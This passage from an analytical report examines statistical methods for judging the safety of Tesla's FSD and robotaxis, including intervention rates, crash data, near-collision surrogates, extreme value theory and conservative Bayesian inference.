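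Tesla has also said it wants to interrupt drivers less. Topka cites company statements from August 2025 about reducing the need for driver attention, and in November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla would soon "allow you to text and drive, essentially". Reuters found six months later that Tesla had not done so. Any such change would raise m, so a collision rate measured under stricter monitoring would no longer describe the product. The same problem arises when North American figures are applied to Europe. Tesla notes that its figures on warnings before lane changes come from the North American monitoring system. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), a letter from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), lists questions the council had put to the Dutch regulator, including requests for evidence that the monitoring works and for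 figures on how hands-off driving affects reaction times.

### Legal responsibility

Tesla holds the driver of a Level 2 car responsible at all times, but American courts don't have to place all the responsibility on the driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

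McGee admitted being distracted and settled separately. The jury still held Tesla partly responsible because its technology had failed, Fortune (2025) reports. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a summary of a brief supporting Tesla. The verdict against Tesla was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages and $43 million in compensation. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

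The split verdict fits h × m, in which a collision requires both a failure by the system and a failure by the driver to prevent it. It also suggests that a developer can't exclude crashes in which the driver was looking at a phone if driver interventions lower its collision rate. Those interventions and crashes both belong to the combined record of car and driver, which Tesla asks regulators to judge.

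The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would make carmakers adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The case was still pending in August.

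## Estimating safety without the driver, from interventions and robotaxis

The collision record of a supervised car can't show h, the rate at which the system would crash if nobody intervened. A developer can estimate h from drivers' interventions, or measure it by removing the driver and counting crashes. Tesla has published some data of both kinds.

### What an intervention rate measures

Developers often quote miles per intervention, the distance driven divided by the number of times a human took over. This metric counts a takeover the same way whether the car was being slow behind a bin lorry or hadn't seen a child in the road. Many interventions are hard to classify as necessary or unnecessary, because a cautious driver takes over before it's clear whether the car would have stopped.

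Write r for interventions per mile, q for the share of them that prevented a collision, and λ for the rate of collisions that happened anyway. Then

h = λ + r × q

Miles per intervention gives only r. One source for FSD is a tracker that owners contribute to by logging problems on the car's screen during a trip. Fortune (2025) reported that the tracker showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles for version 13.2.9, then the latest. That figure is compatible with both of the hypothetical systems in the last section. If one in 30 of those disengagements prevented a crash, FSD would resemble System A, which crashes every 10,000 miles without its driver. If only one in 3,700 did, it would resemble System B, which crashes every million miles without its driver.

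The sample is made up of volunteers who choose where to drive and decide what to log. The tracker also gives weekly recognition to its top contributors, which someone could earn on an easy commute or by returning to a junction that FSD gets wrong. Adding more volunteers of the same kind would make the 340-mile figure more precise but no more representative.

### Replaying an intervention in simulation

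A developer can estimate q by simulating what would have happened without each takeover. The car's recording shows where everyone was and how fast they were moving when the driver took control. Engineers rebuild that scene in a simulator, start the car at the same position and speed, and let the same release keep driving. If the simulated car hits something in the next few seconds, the takeover counts as an averted collision, and the impact speed indicates how severe it would have been.

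The result depends heavily on how the simulator moves other road users. Suppose a cyclist is 10 metres from the car's path and riding at 5 metres per second when the driver brakes, and in the simulation the car keeps going. A simulated cyclist who reacts after one second and brakes at 3 m/s² stops 0.8 metres short of the path, but one who reacts half a second later rides into it. If the simulator replays the cyclist's recorded movements instead, it may show a collision that any real cyclist would have avoided, or miss a collision because the recorded cyclist was responding to a car that braked.

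End-to-end networks are also harder to simulate. Engineers can give a modular planner a list of simulated objects, but a network that drives from camera images needs the images its cameras would have captured on a path the car never took. If the generated images look slightly wrong, the network may drive differently than it would on the road. A developer should therefore run the simulator on stretches where nobody intervened and check that it reproduces what the car did, including any real collisions. The developer should also report q under several assumptions about how quickly other people react.

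Waymo published an analysis of this kind in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator, its cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and simulating the operators' takeovers as if they had not intervened produced 29 more. By this estimate, the operators prevented about 60% of the 47 contacts, so counting only the actual ones would have put h at well under half its estimated value.

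### California's reports and reliability growth

The main public record of interventions comes from California, which requires companies testing autonomous cars on its roads to report their mileage and disengagements each year. Companies must report takeovers when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take immediate control. Each company decides which takeovers were required for safety, so a company that counts them more readily looks worse than another with the same car. A company can also lower its disengagement rate by testing on easier roads, such as wide suburban streets. The reports don't cover Tesla's customers because FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system.

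Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data to study a different question, which was whether past disengagements could predict future ones while the software kept changing. They used reliability-growth models, which engineers developed for software whose faults they find and fix during testing. In one common form, the expected number of failures after n miles is

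N(n) = a · n^b

where a and b come from fitting the curve to past data, and b below 1 means that failures are becoming rarer. As a hypothetical example, take b = 0.5 and 100 disengagements in the first 100,000 miles. The model predicts only 100 more over the next 300,000 miles. By then the rate has halved, from one per 2,000 miles to one per 4,000.

Different growth models can fit the same history but give different forecasts, so Zhao and colleagues didn't trust any single model. They compared each model's past forecasts with what happened next, then used the errors to correct later forecasts, a step called recalibration. They concluded that the corrected models could be valuable for planning tests.

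Zhao and colleagues didn't treat the forecasts of disengagements per mile as forecasts of safety. They call that reading wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it rewards a company for improving the number instead of the car. They also note that better software can make drivers complacent. The rate would then fall both because the software needs fewer interventions and because drivers miss some of those it still needs. Growth models also suit faults that stay fixed once repaired, whereas a retrained network can lose abilities it had. A former Tesla employee told Reuters that miles between interventions "would go up and down like the stock market".

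### Tesla's fixed-route tests

Study 7 in Tesla's European file avoids some of these problems by fixing the routes. Between June and November 2025, trained safety drivers made 611 drives with FSD on six routes, one each in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Tesla chose routes with many trams, cyclists and difficult junctions, and says it had not trained FSD on those routes. Each encounter with a listed feature, such as a crosswalk, counts as a test, and FSD fails if the driver takes over to keep the car safe or to prevent a traffic violation.

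| Feature | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 99.2% |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Bus lane to avoid | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |
| Highway exit | 861 | 51 | 94.1% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 99.0% |

Each run contains about 381 tests. With a 99% pass rate, the chance of completing a run without a failure would be 0.99^381, or about 2%, if failures were independent. The average run had 3.7 failed tests. For a 99% chance of completing a run without a failure, FSD could fail only one test in 38,000.

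The true share of clean runs is probably higher than 2%, because a single takeover can count as several failures. A takeover at a junction, for example, could fail the intersection, traffic light and crosswalk tests together. If each takeover failed three tests, there would be about 1.2 takeovers per run, or one every 19 miles, and roughly 29% of runs would be clean. Tesla counts only takeovers at the listed features, so any others would lower that share. Tesla could publish how many of the 611 runs the car finished without a takeover.

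Failures also cluster by place. In daytime results that appear to come from a single city, nearly all the counts are multiples of 97, which suggests 97 runs past the same 51 bus stops, 48 traffic lights and three bus lanes. The three bus lanes produced 58 failures in 291 tests. Every pass of a bus stop also seems to count as a test, even when no bus is there, which adds easy tests to the total. Tesla's confidence intervals treat all 233,021 tests as independent, but the tests are repeated visits to a few thousand places in six cities. The intervals are therefore much too narrow for predicting how FSD would perform in another city.

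Tesla emphasises that no safety-critical events occurred, but the drivers were intervening to prevent them. The missing figure is again q. The 611 runs covered about 14,200 miles. Over that distance, people driving Teslas manually on Europe's local access roads, the most dangerous class, would be expected to have about 0.036 collisions, counting both major and minor ones. To match that rate without a driver, FSD could have had a collision in no more than about one in 60,000 of its failed tests. Many of the failures may have been harmless, such as a missed exit or a wheel in a bus lane. Tesla has the recordings it needs to replay all 2,267 failures.

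### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service measures h more directly. It opened in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of each car and other staff watching remotely. Both the monitors and the remote staff could take control. Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, according to Motorhead, though Reuters still saw some in May. Dallas and Houston followed in April and three Florida cities in July.

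The fleet was small for most of that time. In January Musk claimed 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, but Reuters reported in May that city officials put the Austin fleet at about 50. The Austin fleet must have grown several-fold since then, because Tesla reported 438,000 driverless miles there for the week ending October 18 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*), which would have required each of 50 cars to drive about 1,250 miles a day.

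The choice of mileage matters here too. Tesla had 2.5 million paid robotaxi miles by July, but The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that only 380,000 of them were without a monitor in the car. The 2.5 million presumably includes miles in the Bay Area, where a person sits in the driver's seat. Driverless miles reached just under 2 million by the end of September.

For crashes, Motorhead counts 24 driverless ones in NHTSA's reports for the same period, all since May. The two figures give

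24 / 2.0 million = 12 crashes per million miles

With a Poisson interval, the rate compares with two others as follows:

| Fleet | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, monitors in the car, to early 2026 | 14 | 0.8 million (estimated) | 17.5 (9.6–29.4) |
| Tesla, driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | 2.0 million | 12.0 (7.7–17.9) |
| Waymo, to late 2025 | 1,267 | 125 million | 10.1 (9.6–10.7) |

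The monitored figures come from EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) and the Waymo figures from Electrek. Tesla's crash rate did not visibly rise after it removed the monitors, but the software and the cities had also changed, and the intervals overlap widely. Electrek notes that there are no data on how often the monitors prevented a crash. If Tesla replayed the monitors' takeovers in simulation, it could compare the predicted crash rate with the actual rate after they left, which would be a rare real-world test of the simulator.

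Tesla's driverless crashes appear to have grown more slowly than its driverless miles. Tesla had probably driven about half a million driverless miles by the end of July, with nine crashes, and drove about 1.5 million in the next two months, with 15. The rate fell from roughly 18 crashes per million miles to 10, although chance could explain a drop of that size. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles, citing a rise from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September.

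Tesla's July claim of "zero notable incidents" depends on the word "notable", since NHTSA's reports list six driverless crashes for May and June alone.

### Remote drivers

A remote operator may still drive a robotaxi that has no safety monitor in the car. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January 22. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five, and in two it left the operator out of the field for who was driving. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla filing that does classify a crash as a remote-operator collision. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a person driving remotely at the time of the crash.

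An assessor of the whole service should count these crashes, because the passengers were in a car that could not finish the trip by itself. Excluding the three would lower the rate only from 12 to 10.5 per million miles. Crash reports leave a larger gap by omitting every remote takeover that ended safely. To estimate h for the software alone, Tesla would have to publish the number of remote takeovers per mile and replay those in which the car was still moving.

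### What the comparison with human drivers can bear

The total count of robotaxi crashes is a poor guide to harm, because companies must report many crashes that a human driver would never mention to the police. Critics have compared Tesla's crash rate with a human average of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. Electrek calculated from an early version of the monitored record that Tesla's robotaxis crashed nine times as often. By the same standard, Waymo's driverless cars, at one crash per 83,000 miles, would be six times as bad as people. Electrek estimates that adding unreported crashes brings the human figure to about one per 200,000 miles. Waymo's cars would still look twice as dangerous as human drivers, yet they have 82% fewer injury crashes in Waymo's matched comparison.

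Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin on September 3. Two months later, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) put its total at eight crashes. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four of these happened in driverless service, all at about 5 mph or less, and the two with injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September report from Dallas that lists an injury with hospitalization. The car had driven over a pothole at 29 mph, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care.

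Severe outcomes allow a better comparison. Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October, covering 3.1 million miles up to October 18. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026) says the report listed no injuries and no airbag deployments. Police data suggested that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance. If the robotaxis were only as safe as that benchmark, the chance of no airbag deployments would be e^(−4), or 1.8%. The Dallas passenger seems to contradict the claim of no injuries, but even with one injury, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 4.7, about half the benchmark's nine.

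This is evidence that the service has fewer severe crashes than average drivers. It also rules out anything like System A, which would have had about 310 major collisions over that distance. System B would have had three on average, with a 5% chance of none.

The comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark, however. DoNews reports that the service runs from 6 a.m. to midnight, so a fair human rate would exclude driving outside those hours, as well as older cars. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have 0.76 major collisions per million miles on North American urban collectors. At that rate, they would have an expected 2.4 major collisions in 3.1 million miles and a 9% chance of none. The robotaxis would need 3.9 million miles without an airbag deployment to beat that baseline at 95% confidence, and they were driving 558,000 miles a week by mid-October. A claim about deaths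 would require 275 million miles without one, which would take more than nine years at that pace.

Injury counts can also change after publication. EVXL reports that Tesla updated a July 2025 crash report five months later to add minor injuries and a hospitalization. An assessor should therefore treat counts from the most recent months as provisional.

The record also applies only to the places where Tesla's robotaxis have driven. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla filmed the Austin zone for months before the launch and annotated its traffic lights and signs, while the Utah labeling staff doubled to about 300. One said the company had trained the car for particular streets and that "you can't get creative outside of that". The robotaxis also run a modified version of FSD, so their crash rate is weak evidence about an owner's car in a town where Tesla hasn't done this preparation.

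## Estimating crash rates from near-collisions

Close calls are far more common than serious crashes, and even a fleet with no serious crashes has them. Off the highway in North America, FSD brakes harder than 3 m/s² about 3,050 times per million miles and triggers automatic emergency braking about 43 times, but has only 0.34 major collisions. Under the Poisson model, it takes about 2 million miles to estimate the emergency-braking rate to within 20%, and about 280 million to estimate the collision rate with the same precision.

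Near-collisions are more common than crashes, and researchers call them surrogate events. Using them to estimate crash rates greatly reduces the amount of driving needed, but only if the developer can show how near-collisions relate to crashes.

### Four surrogate events

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before two road users hit each other if both keep their current speed and direction. A car 20 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second has a TTC of 2 seconds. Analysts usually keep the lowest value from each encounter. As Borsos, Farah and colleagues point out, TTC requires the two to be on a collision course. A car that crosses a junction just behind a cyclist may never have been on one.

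Post-encroachment time covers that case. It is the time between one road user leaving the spot where the two paths cross and the other arriving there. If the cyclist clears the spot and the car reaches it 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

Hard braking means any deceleration above a chosen threshold. It is easy to record, but the threshold varies. Tesla counts braking of 3 m/s² or more as hard, while *The Harsh Truth* (2026), a study of streets in Milan, notes that researchers routinely treat anything above roughly 1.5 to 2 m/s² as risky.

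Automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates when the car's software predicts an imminent collision. Activations are rarer than hard braking and usually more serious. But the number of activations depends on the software that detects the hazard, so an update that makes AEB less sensitive lowers the number even if the driving stays the same.

### Two conditions

Write s for the number of surrogate events per mile and c for the number of collisions per surrogate event. The collision rate is then s × c, and the comparison between a system (F) and manual driving (M) becomes

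λ_F / λ_M = (s_F / s_M) × (c_F / c_M)

A developer who reports only the first ratio on the right is assuming that the second equals 1. That requires two things.

The surrogate events must share their causes with collisions. A driver looking at a phone brakes late, which sometimes ends in a hard stop and sometimes in a crash, so hard braking gives information about distraction. But a car whose network doesn't register a grey lorry against a grey sky won't brake for it, so the car could drive for years without a near-collision and then hit such a lorry. Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018) make a similar distinction in *TRUST-ME*, the report of a Swedish research project. Late detection of an object shows up in near-collision data, but the failure of an electronic control unit may not.

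The system and the baseline must also have the same number of collisions per surrogate event. Suppose human drivers have one crash per 400 AEB activations. A system with 80% fewer activations but one crash per 100 has 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 times as many crashes, so an 80% reduction in activations corresponds to only a 20% reduction in crashes.

Decent evidence links hard braking to crashes when humans drive. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) finds that road segments in California and Virginia with higher hard-braking rates tend to have higher rates of police-reported crashes, even after adjustment for road class, ramps and changes in the number of lanes. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight signalised intersections, which found a strong link for hard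 braking more than 400 feet before the stop line.

These results help a road authority find dangerous junctions. They come from comparing roads, so they don't establish the second condition for a safety argument, which has to compare drivers. A badly designed junction makes everybody brake harder and crash more, but that doesn't mean a network that brakes gently will crash less.

### Extreme value theory

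Extreme value theory is a way to estimate the rate of events more severe than any in the data. For crashes, this means measuring how quickly near-collisions become rarer as they become more severe, then extending that trend to the point of collision. Engineers first used the theory to decide what forces a structure must withstand. Others have since applied it to finance and, more recently, to rare failures of language models.

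*On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) describes two versions. Both need a scale on which larger values are worse, so analysts negate the time to collision (TTC). A TTC of 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5, and a crash is 0.

The older version uses block maxima. An analyst divides the driving into equal blocks, perhaps of 1,000 miles each, and keeps only the worst value in each block. Those values then go into a formula called the generalized extreme value distribution:

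P(worst value in a block ≤ z) = exp( −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) )

The location μ sets where the worst values typically lie, the scale σ sets how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly more extreme values become rarer. The chance that a block contains a crash is 1 minus this expression at z = 0.

The formula is justified mathematically because the maxima of large blocks tend towards this family of curves, much as averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve, almost regardless of what is being measured. Blocks that are too small make the approximation poor, but large ones leave few maxima to fit. The method also discards useful data, because if a car has two dangerous encounters in the same 1,000 miles, the analyst keeps only the worse one.

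The newer version avoids this by keeping every encounter past a threshold, such as a TTC below 1.5 seconds. Write y for the amount by which an encounter passes the threshold, so that a TTC of 1.1 seconds gives y = 0.4. For a threshold that is extreme enough, these excesses approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ now describes the excesses, so its value differs from the one for block maxima. If ξ is positive, the probability of an encounter falls slowly as severity increases. If ξ is negative, the excess cannot be larger than σ/|ξ|.

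The threshold is hard to choose. If it is too lenient, ordinary driving affects the fitted curve, and if it is too strict, too few encounters remain to fit. Analysts usually refit the curve at many thresholds and look for a range in which its shape stays steady.

### A worked example

Suppose a car has an encounter with a TTC below 1.5 seconds once per 1,000 miles, and the fitted scale is 0.35 seconds. A crash is an excess of 1.5 seconds. With a shape of −0.2, the chance that an encounter ends in a crash is

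(1 − 0.2 × 1.5 / 0.35)^5 = (1/7)^5 = 1 in 16,807

At one encounter per 1,000 miles, that makes one crash per 17 million miles. Other shapes give very different answers:

| Shape ξ | Encounters per crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 269 | 270,000 |
| −0.2 | 16,807 | 17 million |
| −0.23 | 105 million | 105 billion |
| −0.25 | No crashes | No crashes |

The last row comes from the hard limit. With a shape of −0.25, the largest possible excess is 0.35 / 0.25 = 1.4 seconds, so the TTC can never fall below 0.1 seconds. The fitted curve therefore implies that the car can't crash, which isn't credible.

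These curves are hard to tell apart from the encounters alone, even though the crash rates they imply range from very high to zero. In 250,000 miles the car would have about 250 encounters. About 54 of them would have a TTC below 1 second if the shape were −0.1, 46 if it were −0.2 and 43 if it were −0.25. Below half a second, the counts would be about 9, 4 and 2.

Under standard theory, the 95% margin of error for the shape parameter ξ is about 1.96 × (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of encounters. With 250 encounters and a true shape of −0.2, the interval runs from −0.3 to −0.1. The fitted scale would also shift, offsetting part of the error, but the data would still be compatible with anything from one crash per 840,000 miles to no crashes at all. A developer who reports only the best estimate of one crash per 17 million miles leaves out this uncertainty.

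### How well predictions match observed crashes

Songchitruksa's 2004 Purdue University dissertation, *Innovative Non-Crash-Based Safety Estimation*, applied extreme value theory to road crashes to avoid the assumption in earlier surrogate methods that the risk per event is the same at every location. In 2006, Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko, who had supervised the dissertation, published estimates for intersections they had observed with cameras and compared them with confidence intervals from crash records. Nilsson and colleagues note that the observation time was so short that the estimates varied a lot and were difficult to validate.

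A 2017 paper, reprinted in a report by Nilsson and colleagues, tested the method on cars. Test drivers covered about 250,000 km, mainly in Germany and Sweden, and the data contained no collisions. The paper used the brake threat number, which is the braking a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the braking it can manage. At 1, the brakes alone can no longer prevent a crash. Åsljung and Fredriksson report in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* that the choice of measure significantly affects the conclusions, and Åsljung found that the brake threat number gave more credible results than time to collision (TTC).

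Three thresholds looked plausible, and they gave these estimates for rear-end collisions:

| Source of the estimate | Distance between rear-end collisions |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.206 | 1.5 million km |
| Threshold of 0.26 | 5.7 million km |
| Threshold of 0.351 | More than 10 billion km |
| German crash statistics | 3.85 million km |

The figure from crash statistics lies within the 90% confidence interval for all three thresholds, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the best estimates differ by a factor of several thousand. The method is still attractive because near-collision data can support a stronger claim from the same driving distance. For the middle threshold, the lower limit at 95% confidence is 830,000 km between collisions, ten times the 83,000 km that the rule of three would give for the same distance without a collision.

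That gain depends on picking the right threshold. The middle threshold had a long stable range and used more of the data than the strictest, but the paper also describes it as realistic because its estimate comes closest to the crash statistics. A developer with a new network has no crash statistics, so they can't make this comparison.

The estimate failed at the strictest threshold. Several of the most severe values clustered around 0.55, possibly because trained drivers won't let a situation get much worse than that, and the fitted curve then implied that the cars would hardly ever crash. Supervised FSD could easily produce the same pattern. If its drivers always take over before the TTC falls below half a second, the largest excess over a 1.5-second threshold is 1 second, and with a scale of 0.35 the fitted shape would be about −0.35. The curve would predict no crashes, regardless of what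 the network would have done had no one intervened. Extreme value theory therefore can't recover h, the crash rate without a driver, from encounters that a driver cut short.

The most recent comparison with crash records uses simulated human traffic. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, modelled five signalised intersections in Leeds with a simulator trained on recorded driving. They simulated an hour of traffic at each intersection five times and extrapolated from the simulated times to collision to crashes per year. All five predictions fell within the 95% intervals for the observed crash rates when they fitted each run separately and averaged the results, but only three did when they pooled the runs before fitting.

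At one intersection, the two procedures gave 1.79 and 0.01 crashes a year from the same simulated traffic. At another, the fitted shape parameter ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 between runs. The observed rates were also easy to match, because each intersection had only one to eight crashes in three years. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen inside all five intervals.

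Liu and colleagues also counted the crashes in the simulation itself, but these counts were useless for predicting real crashes. At one intersection with fewer than three real crashes a year, the simulated rate was equivalent to 47,304 a year. They suggest this happened because the software had learned from many near-collisions but few or no crashes. Developers who replay interventions in simulation face the same problem, because their simulated road users are also trained on data with few collisions.

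Carmakers already use this method. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) applies the brake threat number to field data from Volvo Cars, chooses the threshold automatically, and estimates a mean time between failures with a confidence interval. Automating the choice stops a developer from picking the threshold that gives the most flattering result. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting the curve, and would be just as narrow if the system had a type of failure that never produces a near-collision.

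### Tesla's emergency-braking figures

Tesla doesn't extrapolate from near-collisions. Study 2 in its European file compares their rates directly, and reports 74 to 84% fewer AEB activations with FSD than in manual driving in North America. The file also gives major collisions for the same ten months and the same miles, so an assessor can check whether the two conditions hold:

| Road class | AEB per million miles, FSD | AEB per million miles, manual | AEB ratio | Major-collision ratio | AEB activations per major collision, FSD | AEB activations per major collision, manual |
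|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 30.9 | 118.6 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 263 | 557 |
| Arterial | 34.4 | 176.0 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 239 | 383 |
| Urban collector | 44.1 | 231.2 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 115 | 304 |
| Local access | 55.9 | 343.8 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 94 | 344 |

The second condition fails on every class of road. FSD has between 1.6 and 3.7 times as many major collisions per AEB activation as manual driving. The mismatch is worst on local access roads, where FSD's advantage is largest for AEB activations and smallest for collisions. FSD had 382 major collisions, but would have had about 160 if each activation carried the same risk as in manual driving.

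Tesla defends using automatic emergency braking (AEB) activations as a safety measure by citing research in which cars with AEB have about half as many rear-end crashes. This shows that AEB works, but not that fewer activations mean safer driving. For example, switching AEB off would cut activations to zero but cause more crashes.

Part of the mismatch may arise because AEB mostly deals with hazards ahead, while major collisions include being hit from the side or from behind, which FSD can do less to prevent. Collisions would then fall by less than AEB activations even if FSD drove very well.

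Driving style is another likely cause. A person who intends to steer around a turning car may get close enough to set off AEB without being in much danger. If FSD hangs back, it avoids that activation but prevents very few crashes. Driving style also affects hard braking, which is 81% less common with FSD on non-highway roads in North America. Training a network for passenger comfort would reduce hard braking even if it didn't make the car better at spotting pedestrians.

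Early takeovers also lower the count. If the network misses a stopped van but the driver brakes in good time, AEB never activates. AEB may also activate just after the driver takes over, so an assessor should ask whether Tesla applies its five-second rule for collisions to AEB as well. If it doesn't, one incident could add a collision to FSD's total and an activation to the manual total, which would produce the sort of mismatch in the table.

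The European data offer some evidence on takeovers, because Tesla trains its engineering operators there to use FSD with as little input as possible. On local access roads they had 37 activations in about 54,000 miles, or 683 per million miles, against 654 for customers driving manually. The 84% reduction seen in North America did not appear. Tesla points out that the sample is small and mixes software versions. The activations also came in clusters, which widens the uncertainty, but not by enough to make an 84% reduction plausible. Perhaps American customers take over early on such streets, or perhaps FSD performed worse on European ones. Tesla's overview still claims reductions of 77 to 97% for Europe, although its regression gives 70% on urban collectors.

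Lane changes show a mismatch in the opposite direction. In Study 3, FSD had 82% fewer AEB activations, 97% fewer forward-collision warnings and 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes. These figures may reflect how Tesla counts lane changes, but an assessor can't apply a single conversion from AEB activations to collisions when even the direction of the error varies between studies.

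Study 2 also includes horn use, which fell by 87% on non-highway roads in Europe. Tesla acknowledges that FSD doesn't sound the horn, so the drop mainly shows that operators followed their instructions to do little.

Surrogate events are more useful for comparing one FSD release with another, since both have the same driving style and similar supervision. Tesla could check whether releases with fewer AEB activations also had proportionally fewer collisions. If they did, a jump in activations could reveal a bad release within days, long before crash counts could. Åsljung tested a monitor of this kind in simulation, and it stopped unsafe software much sooner than one based on collisions. The choice of measure also mattered, since a version that predicted what would happen next recorded four times as many failures when other cars cut in as one that used what had actually happened.

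## Adding prior knowledge with conservative Bayesian inference

Counting near-collisions reduces the miles needed to support a safety claim because they are more common than collisions. An assessor can also reduce the miles needed by using existing evidence about the system, such as simulation results or tests of its emergency-stop software. The classical calculation does not use this evidence, so it requires 275 million miles without a death to show that the system matches the human death rate, even when years of other evidence exist.

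Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier knowledge with test results. The assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. The assessor then multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that rate would produce the observed record, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The result is the posterior, which describes what the assessor should believe after the test. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a version for assessors who can justify only part of a prior.

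### How a prior can supply its own conclusion

Suppose an assessor has enough evidence to be 90% confident that a car will cause at most one death per billion miles, and wants to show that it does no worse than the human rate of 10.9 per billion. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, so the assessor picks a mathematically convenient one that matches the 90% confidence.

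An assessor could represent this belief about the car's death rate with an exponential curve that has 90% of its probability below one death per billion miles. The chance of a rate above the human one is then about 1 in 80 billion, so the assessor is practically certain of the claim before any test driving. Another assessor might keep the same 90% but spread the other 10% evenly between 1 and 1,000 deaths per billion miles, which makes the chance of a rate above the human one almost 10%. Both priors fit the only justified belief, so the first assessor's near-certainty comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

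When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to the choice of curve, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. With plenty of failures, the choice would hardly matter. Under CBI, the assessor states only the 90% belief. The method then finds the lowest posterior confidence that any prior fitting this belief would give.

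### The worst case for a clean record

Write t for the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is at most e, and p for the rate in the claim, which is higher than e. A system with failure rate x has a probability of exp(−xn) of driving n miles without a failure, where exp is the exponential function. The worst prior is the one that makes a clean record count as little as possible in favour of the claim:

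- The probability t has to go on rates between 0 and e. A clean record is least likely at e itself, so all of t goes there.
- The remaining 1 − t could go on rates between e and p, but those would support the claim, so none of it does.
- Among rates above p, the ones just above it are the most likely to produce a clean record, so all of 1 − t goes there.

The posterior confidence in the claim is then

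t·exp(−en) / [ t·exp(−en) + (1 − t)·exp(−pn) ]

and the number of clean miles needed for a confidence of c is

n = ln( c(1 − t) / ((1 − c)t) ) / (p − e)

If p is 10.9 deaths per billion miles and e is 1 per billion, every 70 million miles without a death doubles the odds that the claim is true. An assessor with t = 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs slightly more than one doubling to reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. An assessor who starts at even odds needs more than four doublings.

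| Prior confidence t | Clean miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 519 million |
| 0.5 | 297 million |
| 0.8 | 157 million |
| 0.9 | 75 million |
| 0.95 | None |

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs fewer miles than the classical 275 million only if t is above about 0.56. Unlike the classical 95%, CBI's 95% is a probability that this system is no worse than human drivers.

Zhao and colleagues proved the underlying theorem for vehicles in 2019. With no failures, their worst-case prior has the same two points. Their formula differs only in using (1 − x)^n instead of exp(−xn), and the two are almost identical at such low rates. They set e to one hundredth of the human rate and calculated that 69 million miles were needed with t = 0.9 and 476 million with t = 0.1, and the formula above reproduces both figures.

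The theorem also implies that no amount of clean driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below e. The assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is lower than e, so the worst-case prior puts no probability on lower rates.

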